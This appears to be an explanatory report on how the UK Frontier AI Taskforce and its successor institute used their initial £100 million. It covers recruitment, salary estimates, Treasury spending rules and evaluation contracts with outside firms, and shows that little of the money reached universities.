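# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce spent its £100 million, and what reached universities

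## What the £100 million was announced for, April to September 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government that recruited researchers in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models for risks to public safety and national security. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April 2023, when it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, and renamed that the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham launched as prime minister in July 2026 is a different body, as the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* shows.

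Ministers did not announce the £100 million as a research fund. The share that went to universities matters because they do much of Britain's AI research, but no full public breakdown of the money is known.

### DSIT, UKRI and frontier AI

The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created on 7 February 2023 from parts of the old business and culture departments (DSIT, 2024). The department was less than eleven weeks old when he and Donelan announced the £100 million.

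Most government research grants reach universities through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a separate public body made up of seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK and Research England, which funds English universities. UKRI has its own board but depends on DSIT for its core budget. It came under DSIT, then a new department, in February 2023, and formal responsibility for its accounts followed on 1 April (UKRI, 2023). The technology secretary decides how to allocate its budget (UKRI, 2024). UKRI also runs programmes for other parts of government, worth £1.5 billion in 2024–25 on top of its core allocation (UKRI, 2025). Ministers therefore had an established way to pass Taskforce money to universities if they wanted to.

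"Frontier AI" is the government's term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do and how safe it is. For example, it might check whether the model can help someone write malicious software or work with dangerous biology.

### From public services to risk evaluation

The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, focused instead on foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on very large data sets and can be applied to many different tasks. Sunak and Donelan wanted safe and reliable models, a "sovereign" British capability in building and using them, and wide adoption across the economy. They expected the Taskforce to invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in procurement for public services, with the first public-service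 pilots to start within six months. They called the £100 million "initial start-up funding" but did not say over what period it would be spent or how it would be divided between purposes.

That release does not mention universities or research grants. In it, the government promised a body of "government and industry experts". The person in it closest to academia was Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, who welcomed the investment and looked forward to working with the government's partners. A month later, the DSIT minister Paul Scully (2023) described the money in much the same way in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. He said the Taskforce would invest it in "key opportunities" to support the development of models and raise British capability, and would develop uses in public services, including healthcare,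 and in national security.

The emphasis began to shift towards safety research on 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before that autumn's international summit on AI safety as "a key focus" for the coming months. The Taskforce would now draw expertise from academia as well as government and industry. Hogarth went further in a post that appears in ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* (2023), calling AI safety a badly under-resourced field and presenting the £100 million as a national commitment to expand research funding for it. An academic reading that in June could reasonably have expected grants, although Hogarth did not say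 that the research would take place in universities.

By 7 September, the plan was to do much of the work inside government. In its first progress report, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its new mission was to build a research team in government that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Hogarth argued that technical evaluations needed a neutral third party, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". He wanted researchers in government to have the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

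*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, still included strengthening British AI capability and delivering public-sector uses of frontier models in the Taskforce's remit, alongside safety research. Nine days later, in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose (2023), said the Taskforce's core mission was to support the safe and reliable development and deployment of foundation models and to evaluate the risks of frontier ones. He added that it was not competing with companies to build frontier models. Safety had also been part of the remit from the start, and the April release used the word repeatedly. But the order of priorities had changed, which probably changed what the Taskforce would need to buy. Evaluating models requires specialist staff, outside testers and computing power,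 whereas adopting them in hospitals requires procurement. Ministers did not promise universities a share under either version of the remit.

### Other sums from the same months

Several other announcements are easy to confuse with the Taskforce's £100 million. The largest came in the Budget of 15 March 2023, when the chancellor confirmed around £900 million for computing. The UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023) divides this between an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool of AI computing for researchers. The April release on the Taskforce described its £100 million as additional to this money. It also gave the Taskforce a part in steering the computing money, which has probably added to the confusion.

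The Budget's computing plans included another £100 million, for the AIRR. On 1 November, at the opening of the AI Safety Summit, Donelan raised that to £300 million (UKRI, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, 2023). UKRI did not specify whether the extra £200 million was part of the original £900 million or additional to it, so adding the figures together risks counting some of the money twice.

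In August, UKTN's *UK to spend £100m on AI chips* (2023), following the Telegraph, reported that Sunak was about to spend £100 million on AI chips, and that UKRI was leading the purchase and was close to ordering 5,000 graphics processing units from Nvidia. UKRI's account in November gave £100 million as the AIRR's original funding and said that the AIRR's machine in Bristol, Isambard-AI, would have more than 5,000 such chips, which is consistent with the story but does not confirm it. Later official answers do not settle the point. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that DSIT held no central record of when the individual chips in the AIRR's machines were procured. The newspapers were most likely describing the AIRR's £100 million, in which case it was never the Taskforce's money.

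| Sum | Status in 2023 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Announced 24 April | The Taskforce |
| About £900 million | Announced 15 March | Exascale supercomputer and AIRR |
| £100 million, then £300 million | Announced 15 March; increase announced 1 November | AIRR |
| £100 million | Reported in the press in August; no official confirmation of the order | AI chips, with UKRI leading the purchase |
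| £1 million a year for ten years | Announced 15 March | Manchester Prize for AI research, which DSIT was to run |

### How an announced sum becomes spending

A minister's announcement of £100 million does not in itself give anyone the power to spend it. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025) sets out the rules for central government. This edition was published after the Taskforce's time, but the Treasury says its key themes are unchanged from the previous version.

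The department first needs room in its budget. The Treasury and ministers agree budgets covering several years at a spending review, and each department then has considerable freedom to divide up its allocation. Before it can spend the money, the department also needs Parliament's approval, which it normally seeks one financial year (1 April to 31 March) at a time through a document called an Estimate. Money left over at the end of the year does not automatically carry forward. The department must ask the Treasury, and then Parliament, for authority to spend it later, so Hogarth could not simply draw on the £100 million until it ran out.

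Officials then commit the money by signing a contract or awarding a grant. They need Treasury consent to do this, but the Treasury gives each department standing permission up to certain limits. Anything novel or contentious needs specific consent, whatever its size. When officials check a purchase against the limit, they must count its whole-life cost, and if the department can vary how much it orders, they must use the maximum value. The value on a contract can therefore be well above what the supplier eventually receives.

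The last figure, the outturn, is what the department spent in the year. If DSIT had signed a two-year contract worth £2 million at the start of January 2024, with the work spread evenly, the contracted sum would be £2 million immediately. The outturn for 2023–24 would include only the three months of work to the end of March, or £250,000. Someone comparing the two figures could conclude that £1.75 million had gone missing, when it was not yet due.

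A week after the Budget, for example, the science minister, George Freeman (2023), told Parliament in *ICT* that the roughly £900 million for computing was still subject to approval of a business case, the document in which officials justify a project's cost. Details of the spending and its timing would not be available until then.

### Who answered for the money

Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary and most senior civil servant, was also its accounting officer. DSIT (2025) dates her appointment to 7 February 2023, the day the department was created. The UK government's *Public spending* (2021) defines an accounting officer as the person whom Parliament calls to account for an organisation's resources, and who is personally responsible for whether its spending is regular, proper, feasible and good value for money. If Munby thought a proposal failed one of those tests, she could ask her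 minister for a formal direction to go ahead, which the government would normally publish.

In June the government had promised the Taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid vaccines, so that Hogarth and his team could make decisions quickly. By September the terms were clearer and tighter. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but the Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT and worked under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department. A senior official who reported to Munby oversaw its civil servants.

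This arrangement also made the money harder to follow. DSIT reported the Taskforce's spending in its own annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits, rather than in separate accounts. Unless the department chose to itemise that spending, it would appear only as part of a larger total.

### Five ways to reach a university

Public money or help can reach a university by several routes, and they leave different people in charge of the work.

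With a grant, the researchers propose a project and largely direct it. The Treasury tells officials not to confuse grants with purchases, because a department pays a grant as a matter of policy and not in return for a service. The department still sets conditions, and its accounting officer must make sure the recipient meets them.

Under a contract, the government specifies a service, pays for it and receives the result. It may hold a competition or make a direct award, which means giving the contract to a supplier without a competition. A university laboratory contracted to test a model's knowledge of biology earns money from its expertise, but the government decides what to test.

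In a paid secondment, a university lends a researcher to the government for a time, and the government covers some or all of the salary. The researcher keeps their university post but takes direction from the government. The payment is a poor measure of new research at the university, because it reimburses a cost while the university loses the researcher's time. Universities are also not always paid when the government borrows an academic. When the Taskforce announced that Yarin Gal would become its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, it did not say whether Oxford would receive anything.

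Capital funding pays for a building or a machine, and the sums can be very large. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, for example, names the University of Edinburgh as the preferred home of the exascale system. The host university usually runs the facility, but the funder can set conditions on its use and may keep a financial claim on it in case the university sells it or changes its purpose. Hosting a machine also does not determine who gets to use it. The Taskforce, for example, was to have priority access to the AIRR, whose machines stood at Bristol and Cambridge.

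Finally, the government can give researchers free computing time. The researchers choose their own experiments, but whoever allocates the hours decides which projects run and for how long. Computing time does not cover salaries, but it may be worth more to a small AI group than a modest grant, because such groups often cannot afford the chips.

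## Hiring researchers and borrowing academics, June to November 2023

When Ian Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to contact him. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety," he wrote in a thread copied to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. He wanted people who could help to "build out state capacity", meaning the government's ability to understand and test the technology, and did not mention grants.

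The Taskforce first spent money on people's time. Most of the researchers it announced came from companies and non-profits, and a few were academics who kept their university posts.

### Hogarth's evidence to the Lords

Hogarth described the early spending to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September. When Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked how he intended to spend the money, he replied, "Primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government" (*Large language models*, transcript, 2023). Those researchers would let the state assess the risks of AI systems and, later, apply AI to public services.

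Harding objected that although AI researchers were very expensive, £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". Hogarth asked how many he should have. When she and the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, pressed him for the current number, he said ten people with "real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professor. He said he planned to hire many more, but that this was difficult because private employers were offering the same people ten times as much to stay.

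Stowell soon returned to the £100 million, saying she assumed Hogarth was not suggesting it would all go on salaries. He answered, "I am just telling you what we have spent it on so far." He said that for the previous 11 weeks the Taskforce had mainly been persuading people to leave academic institutions and AI companies for government.

His first answer, to Harding's question about his plans, sounded like a plan for the whole £100 million, but his second described only the first 11 weeks. He did not say how much the Taskforce had spent in that time, and neither peer asked. His testimony is good evidence that recruitment came first, but it does not establish that most of the money was meant for salaries.

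### Counting the researchers

The only researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in June was Nitarshan Rajkumar, an adviser to Michelle Donelan. The later counts come from Hogarth's evidence, a written answer to Parliament and the progress reports he published every few months.

| Date | Researchers | Years of collective experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| Early September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 |
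| Between 7 September and early November 2023 | 14 | Not given |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |

The answer giving the figure of 14 appears without a date on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. DSIT used the name "Frontier AI Taskforce" in it, so it cannot be earlier than 7 September, when the government adopted that name. DSIT also described the Taskforce as still operating, which suggests the answer predates early November, when ministers turned the Taskforce into the Institute. If officials were counting in the same way as Hogarth, they probably wrote the answer after he told the Lords that he had ten.

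It is also unclear whether all 23 researchers were new. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the Institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's website now summarises this as 23 "new" researchers since October. If all 23 were new, they would have expanded a team of about 14 to 37, yet three months later, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth claimed only "over 30". They would also have added just 18 years of experience between them. The whole technical team probably numbered 23.

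### Why years of experience are a poor measure

Hogarth preferred to measure the state's capacity by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. He proposed this metric in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), and by February 2024 he was calling it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator). In the Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), published on 30 October, he announced that the research team had tripled its capacity in seven weeks, to 150 years of experience.

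Tripling the total years of experience does not necessarily mean tripling the number of researchers. One professor with 20 years in the field adds as much to the total as ten engineers with two years each, but the ten engineers would cost several times as much to employ and could run more experiments. The differences in cost and experiments would be even larger if the professor worked only one day a week. Hogarth did not explain whether he counted part-time researchers in full.

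The average experience per researcher was roughly five years in early September and seven in February. If the team still had 14 researchers at the end of October, the average then was nearly 11. This may be because the Taskforce had just recruited senior people, among them Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a non-profit called Humane Intelligence. Or officials may have left some part-time or visiting researchers out of the 14 while Hogarth included their experience in the 150 years.

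If Hogarth kept the total up to date, it would also have risen without any hiring, because a team of 20 gains five years of combined experience every three months.

### What the researchers cost

The Taskforce did not publish its pay bill, but the Institute's job adverts allow an estimate. In the week after its launch in November 2023, the Institute was offering salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack, which put the average London civil servant's salary at about £39,000.

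About half of that pay was an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. A 2024 AI Safety Institute advert listed base pay of £42,495 to £68,770, an allowance of £42,505 to £66,230 and an average employer pension contribution of 27%. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid the pension contribution on base pay alone. Its advert *Research Engineer Evaluations* listed a contribution of £11,473 for someone on £85,000, which is 27% of the £42,495 base.

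The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Every researcher worked full time, was on the government payroll and earned between £85,000 and £135,000, including those who joined before November 2023.
- The employer's pension contribution was 27% of base pay, or £11,473 to £18,568 a year.
- Employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax, was 13.8% of pay above £9,100, the rate for 2023–24. That comes to £10,474 to £17,374.
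- The growing team in the second row of the table averaged five researchers from mid-June to mid-September 2023, 14 from then to the end of January 2024, and 23 in February and March.
- The figures leave out recruitment fees, offices, equipment, travel and all staff who were not researchers.

On that basis a researcher cost about £107,000 to £171,000 a year.

| Estimated case | Researcher-years | Estimated cost | Share of £100 million |
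|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers for 11 weeks | 2.1 | £0.2 million to £0.4 million | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Growing team, mid-June 2023 to March 2024 | 10.3 | £1.1 million to £1.8 million | 1.1% to 1.8% |
| 14 researchers for a full year | 14 | £1.5 million to £2.4 million | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| 30 researchers for a full year | 30 | £3.2 million to £5.1 million | 3.2% to 5.1% |

The figure in the first row is too high for the period Hogarth was describing, because it assumes that all ten researchers had started in June. When he told the Lords that the money was going primarily on recruitment, total spending was still very small, and the researchers' pay had probably come to less than £400,000.

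Harding's arithmetic was correct. At these rates, £100 million would pay for between 585 and 935 researchers for one year. Even if Hogarth had reached 60 researchers and paid them all at the top of the range, the money would have covered their pay for nearly ten years.

His point about private offers changes the calculation, though. At ten times the advertised salaries, or £850,000 to £1.35 million, £100 million would pay for only 74 to 118 researcher-years, before pensions and tax. The comparison is plausible for the most sought-after people, but less likely to hold for every software engineer on the team. The Stack cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million in 2018. The Taskforce was not trying to match such offers. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in October. The Taskforce seems to have been short of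 willing candidates in its first months, well before it was short of money.

The omitted costs could be large relative to the estimate, but including them would still leave most of the £100 million for other things. Doubling the cost of each researcher brings the total for the period to March 2024 to about £3.5 million at most. The cost of the civil servants who ran the Taskforce is harder to estimate, because DSIT did not publish their number. Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, told MPs on 13 December 2023 that DSIT's dedicated AI teams had around 120 staff, in a department of a little over 2,000 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Many of them worked on regulation and other policy. But even if all 120 had worked for the Taskforce for a full year, at the top researcher's cost, the bill would have been £20.5 million, or about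 a fifth of the £100 million.

The salaries may be hard to find in the accounts because of how they were classified. In a policy paper reposted by the Republic of Agora (2025), the writers urged DSIT to build on the Institute's example by reclassifying other technology jobs as research and development spending, so that it could pay more. They imply that the Institute had already done this with its own posts. If they are right, some of what DSIT records as research spending may be its own staff's pay, and readers could mistake it for money paid to outside researchers.

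### How people joined

The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition. The Institute's 2024 adverts offered posts of 12 to 24 months under several arrangements, including a "temporary (not fair and open)" appointment, a loan and a secondment. A researcher on a temporary appointment joins the government payroll for a fixed time, unlike one on secondment.

Temporary appointments became an established hiring route. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), which lists people whom departments hired under exceptions to the competition rule, includes a research engineer and a technical engagement lead at the Institute on 24-month temporary appointments. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the regulator had also raised the number of exceptions DSIT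 could use, in return for better reporting. Both documents describe later practice, so they do not show how the first ten researchers joined, but they make it unsafe to assume that a researcher with a university background was on secondment from a university.

The first team does not appear to have come mainly from universities. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that its members had experience from the companies Microsoft and DeepMind, the non-profits Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley.

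### The academics' terms

Yarin Gal held the most senior research post as the Taskforce's first research director. He kept his job at Oxford, where he led the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. The arrangement lasted well beyond the summit. He was still one of the research directors in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* page still listed him in that role after the Institute changed its name in 2025. The government did not publish how many days a week he worked as research director.

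David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a more limited job. He was to help the Taskforce decide what to research, and in what order, before the November summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) called the role "consultative". In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months. Hogarth did not mention any funding for Krueger's group at Cambridge.

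Rajkumar was a doctoral student, so he had no university salary for the government to reimburse. Donelan recruited him directly, and he joined DSIT in April 2023, two months before Hogarth arrived. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report that Rajkumar had put his PhD "on pause", but told the Lords five days later that he had "dropped out". The written version is probably the more careful one. Rajkumar was already working for the department as Donelan's adviser, so it is unclear whether his salary ever came out of the £100 million.

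Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and professor at the Université de Montréal in Canada, joined the external advisory board, which did not run the Taskforce's experiments. Hogarth named seven board members in September, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Bengio was the only one he introduced as holding a university post. The board gave the Taskforce academic advice but did not channel money to British universities.

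### Who paid whom

Hogarth was unpaid, as he told the Lords in September and Munby confirmed to MPs in December. He also had to sell investments that fell within the Taskforce's remit. Munby told the MPs that Hogarth would sell them at the value they had when he was appointed, so that he could not profit from what he learned in the job.

The government did not disclose a salary or fee for Gal, Krueger or Bengio, or any payment to their universities. In the first progress report, Hogarth used the word "secondment" only for Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Gal and Krueger could still have been on secondment.

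In an early advert, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, the Institute asked for at least four days a week for at least six months. It was open to a secondment if the applicant's employer agreed, but did not say who would pay for it. An academic on those terms would have had at most one working day a week left for their university, which would have needed to release them from most of their duties.

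The effect on a university's finances would depend on the arrangement. If DSIT employed the academic directly, the university would receive nothing but could stop paying some of the salary. If the university kept paying the full salary while the academic worked for the government, it would be subsidising the Taskforce. The university would have received money only if the government reimbursed it for a secondment.

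Even if DSIT had repaid Oxford and Cambridge for six months of Gal's and Krueger's full working time, at the highest cost in the estimate above, the two universities would have received about £171,000 between them, or less than 0.2% of the £100 million.

The government did later pay one academic's institution by contract. In a notice on Find a Tender, its procurement website, officials said they had chosen Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, to supply experts for the international AI safety report that he chairs. The contract was for work on the report and is not evidence that he or Mila received anything for his seat on the board.

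### What a research group loses

A university or college that saves part of an academic's salary can hire someone else to do some of the academic's work, such as taking tutorials. Gal is also the tutorial fellow in computer science at Christ Church, Oxford, according to the college's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*.

Supervision is harder to cover. Doctoral students often choose a group for its leader, and rely on that person to judge which experiments to run and when a result is ready to publish. The leader also writes most of the grant applications. If they miss a funding round because they are in Whitehall, the group may be short of a postdoctoral researcher a year or two later, long after any reimbursement has stopped. Replacements were also scarce. Donelan told MPs in December that some people reckoned everyone who truly understood frontier AI would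 fit into one train carriage.

The group may benefit too, since a leader who has tested unreleased models will probably return with better research questions and useful contacts, although confidentiality could limit what they can share with students. The effect on Gal's and Krueger's groups is unknown, and would have depended heavily on how many days a week each leader was away.

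## Buying evaluations and computing power, September 2023 to early 2024

While Hogarth was recruiting researchers, DSIT was paying outside organisations to design and run tests of AI models. It had hired one of them, the American cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, by 24 July 2023, five weeks after the government appointed Hogarth. By the end of October he had named 11 partner organisations, none of them a university.

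### The 11 partners

Hogarth announced six partners in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report on 7 September, added three over the following weeks, and named Apollo Research and OpenMined on 30 October.

| Partner | Type of body | Task | Contracted by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Non-profit | Assess risks just beyond the most advanced models | |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Contribute to the same work | |
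| RAND | Non-profit | Contribute to the same work | |
| Trail of Bits | Company | Study the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI | £570,800 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | Develop tests of models' effects on society | |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists | |
| Advai | Company | | |
| Faculty | Company | Provide AI safety research services | £487,325 |
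| Gryphon Scientific | Company | Study the use of AI models in the life sciences | £445,263 |
| Apollo Research | AI safety research organisation | Study how humans might lose control of AI systems | |
| OpenMined | Non-profit | Build technical infrastructure for safety research | |

Hogarth did not describe the work of Advai, Faculty or Gryphon in either progress report. The tasks in the table for Faculty and Gryphon come from their contracts.

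An organisation with a blank in the last column may still have been paid, but partners were not necessarily suppliers. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce would be "engaging with" the teams at Redwood and RAND, which could mean anything from a few meetings to a large contract. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its two founders. The three partners with known contracts were all companies.

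Hogarth did not explain how he had chosen the partners. At least one, ARC Evals, was connected to his advisory board. It began at the Alignment Research Center, which board member Paul Christiano had co-founded. In September Hogarth also invited other organisations to get in touch if they thought they could help. University laboratories could have responded, but it is unclear whether any did.

### Contracts before the summit

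DSIT's first contract with Trail of Bits was worth £164,700 and ran for four weeks, to 21 August, according to Contracts Finder (2023), a government website that lists public contracts. The firm was to develop evaluations of foundation models' "cyber capabilities", such as the ability to find a weakness in a piece of software. The contract had already finished when Hogarth announced on 7 September that the Taskforce was "kicking off" a collaboration with Trail of Bits.

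A second contract, for £406,100, ran from 18 September to 30 October. The two procurement websites show different award methods. Contracts Finder (2023) records an order under a framework agreement, in which suppliers first win a place on an approved list. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), on Find a Tender, records a direct award, justified on the grounds that only one firm could do the work. DSIT would not have needed that justification for an order under a framework, so one of the entries is probably wrong.

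Faculty, a London AI company, received the largest single contract. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) lists its value as £487,325 and describes the work only as a link to "a unique capability Faculty have". The contract ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the AI Safety Summit closed, and its entry on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the government's introduction to the summit. The Taskforce was then preparing ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, and listed their four subjects as misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Faculty and Trail of Bits were probably helping with these, although DSIT did not say so in the contract notices.

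Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, had a smaller contract, worth £52,776, from 21 September to 20 November. Gryphon was to study whether large language models could "drive rapid progress in the life sciences" (Contracts Finder (2023)).

These four contracts came to about £1.1 million. In evidence to the Lords on 12 September, Hogarth said that the money was going primarily on recruitment. By then, DSIT had committed £652,025 to research contracts with Trail of Bits and Faculty, while its own researchers' pay had probably come to less than £400,000. Hogarth may still have been right about what the Taskforce had spent, because Faculty's contract was only a week old and DSIT had probably paid little of it.

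### The FutureHouse contract, line by line

In January 2024 DSIT bought biology evaluations from FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco that builds AI systems for scientific research. DSIT's notice on Find a Tender (DSIT, 2024) is typical of those for the Institute's early contracts.

The contract's title is "235084", its value in pounds, which an official apparently typed into the wrong box. A search of contract titles for "AI" or "biology" would not find it.

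The next entries are the buyer (DSIT) and a category code for research and development services. The code could mislead someone looking for research funding, because this was a contract, not a grant.

The description is a single sentence: "AI Safety Institute have required Tool-enabled bio evals to assist with AI Research." In a tool-enabled evaluation, testers let a model use other software, such as a search engine or a program for analysing DNA sequences. A model that does badly on its own may do much better with the right tools, so a test without them could understate the risk. DSIT did not say which models or tools FutureHouse would use, how many tests it would deliver, or by when.

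The contract was worth £235,084, excluding VAT, and had no option to extend. FutureHouse was to do the work in the United States. DSIT gave price as the criterion for choosing the supplier, but it received only one tender.

The section on procedure is contradictory. Officials recorded that the purchase fell outside the scope of the procurement regulations, and then justified it under one of those regulations, which was unnecessary if the regulations did not apply. The same wording appears in the notices for Faculty and Trail of Bits, so officials were probably reusing an old form.

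They cited regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then governed most large public purchases in England. A department normally had to advertise a contract above a certain value and let suppliers compete for it. Regulation 32 allowed exceptions, including one for services that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could provide. This exception applied only if there was no reasonable alternative or substitute, and if the buyer had not created the lack of competition itself by defining its requirements too narrowly.

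Suppose the Institute needed to test models with biology tools that only FutureHouse had built. A direct award would be lawful if no other tools would do, but not if another laboratory's tools would have worked just as well and officials had specified FutureHouse's only because they already knew the team.

DSIT stated in the notice that only FutureHouse could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but did not give them. It may well have been right. DSIT wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work was done inside the leading AI companies. It also wrote that safety research was becoming more common in universities. Without knowing the technical reasons, outsiders cannot judge whether a university group could have done this job.

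The award notice listed DSIT itself, slightly misnamed as the "Department of Science, Innovation and Technology", as the review body for suppliers' challenges. Legal challenges should have gone to the High Court, which officials listed in a later notice.

DSIT gave 18 January 2024 as the date it concluded the contract, but it published the notice that same day, so the two sides may have signed on a different date. *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024), DSIT's notice for a second Gryphon contract, also gives its publication date, 23 January, as the date of conclusion. However, Contracts Finder (2024) lists 15 December as the date DSIT awarded that contract and 15 January as the date Gryphon started work. The Contracts Finder dates may also be unreliable, since two of the Institute's contracts have an award date of New Year's Day.

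Even if FutureHouse signed as early as Gryphon did, it signed after the Taskforce became the Institute in early November. The money could still have come from the original £100 million. In its November paper, DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, which implies that the Taskforce already had a budget for that year as well as for 2023–24. DSIT also divided the Taskforce's work, giving safety research and evaluations to the Institute and leaving public services and British AI capability with its own policy teams. A contract for biology evaluations clearly fell under the Institute's work, but DSIT did not name a budget in the notice.

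### The Institute's other purchases that winter

The FutureHouse contract was one of at least nine that the Institute awarded between mid-December 2023 and the end of January 2024.

| Supplier | Work | Dates in 2024 | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | Research for the Institute's safety programmes | 15 January to 8 April | £267,618 | £392,487 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations and analysis of safeguards | 1 February to 25 April | £195,434 | £293,151 |
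| Ginkgo Bioworks | Automated tests of biological knowledge | | £289,800 | £289,800 |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations with tools | | £235,084 | £235,084 |
| Not identified | Sets of tasks for evaluating AI systems | 8 January to 29 March | | £232,518 |
| Prolific Academic | Participants for a study of AI's help to people | 24 January to 11 March | £220,000 | £220,000 |
| Turing Innovations | Attempts by experts to defeat models' security | 9 February to 21 May | £107,167 | £160,750 |
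| Signature Science | Automated tests of chemical knowledge | 15 January to 10 April | £137,900 | £148,897 |
| Rethink Priorities | Forecasts of AI developments and risks | 8 January to 28 March | £44,134 | £66,201 |

Most of this work concerned specific dangers. Ginkgo, a Boston biotechnology company, was to produce automated tests and identify "red line knowledge", presumably information that a model should never give out. The contract notice, *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024), lists the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which Sunak had broken up almost a year earlier. Signature Science, a Texas company, did the equivalent work for chemistry.

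The Institute hired Prolific Academic, a company, to recruit people for a "human uplift study" under a contract listed at £220,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Such studies compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. This can measure risk better than testing the model alone, because a model might answer biology exam questions perfectly without making a novice any more capable. It is also expensive, because the results depend on having enough participants. Another contract, worth £232,518, was for tests of the models themselves and is harder to trace. Contracts Finder (2024) describes it only as creating "suites of tasks", or evals.

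The supplier closest to a university was Turing Innovations. It shares an address at the British Library with the Alan Turing Institute and appears to be the institute's trading company. The institute works closely with universities but is not one itself. According to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, Turing Innovations did red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or get around its safeguards.

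Several contracts grew by exactly half soon after they began. Pattern Labs' contract rose from £195,434 to £293,151 (Contracts Finder (2024)), Turing Innovations' from £107,167 to £160,750 (Contracts Finder (2024)), and that of Rethink Priorities, an American research non-profit, from £44,134 to £66,201 (Contracts Finder (2024)). Gryphon's contract also grew by exactly half in dollars, the currency in which DSIT had agreed the price.

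The most likely explanation is that officials were adding a third month to two-month contracts, as when Gryphon's went from eight weeks to twelve. But the 2015 regulations also let a department add at most 50% at a time, without a new competition, when it needed extra services from the same supplier. Either way, the Institute was buying research in short blocks and extending them when it wanted more. Some extensions ran past 31 March, so part of their cost should fall in the 2024–25 accounts.

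### How much these contracts add up to

The Taskforce's four contracts and the Institute's nine were worth £3.15 million in total, including extensions. That is about 3% of the £100 million, if all the money came from that fund. Contracts with suppliers with American addresses were worth just over £2 million, and those with Faculty, Prolific and Turing Innovations about £870,000. The rest was for the supplier of the evaluation tasks.

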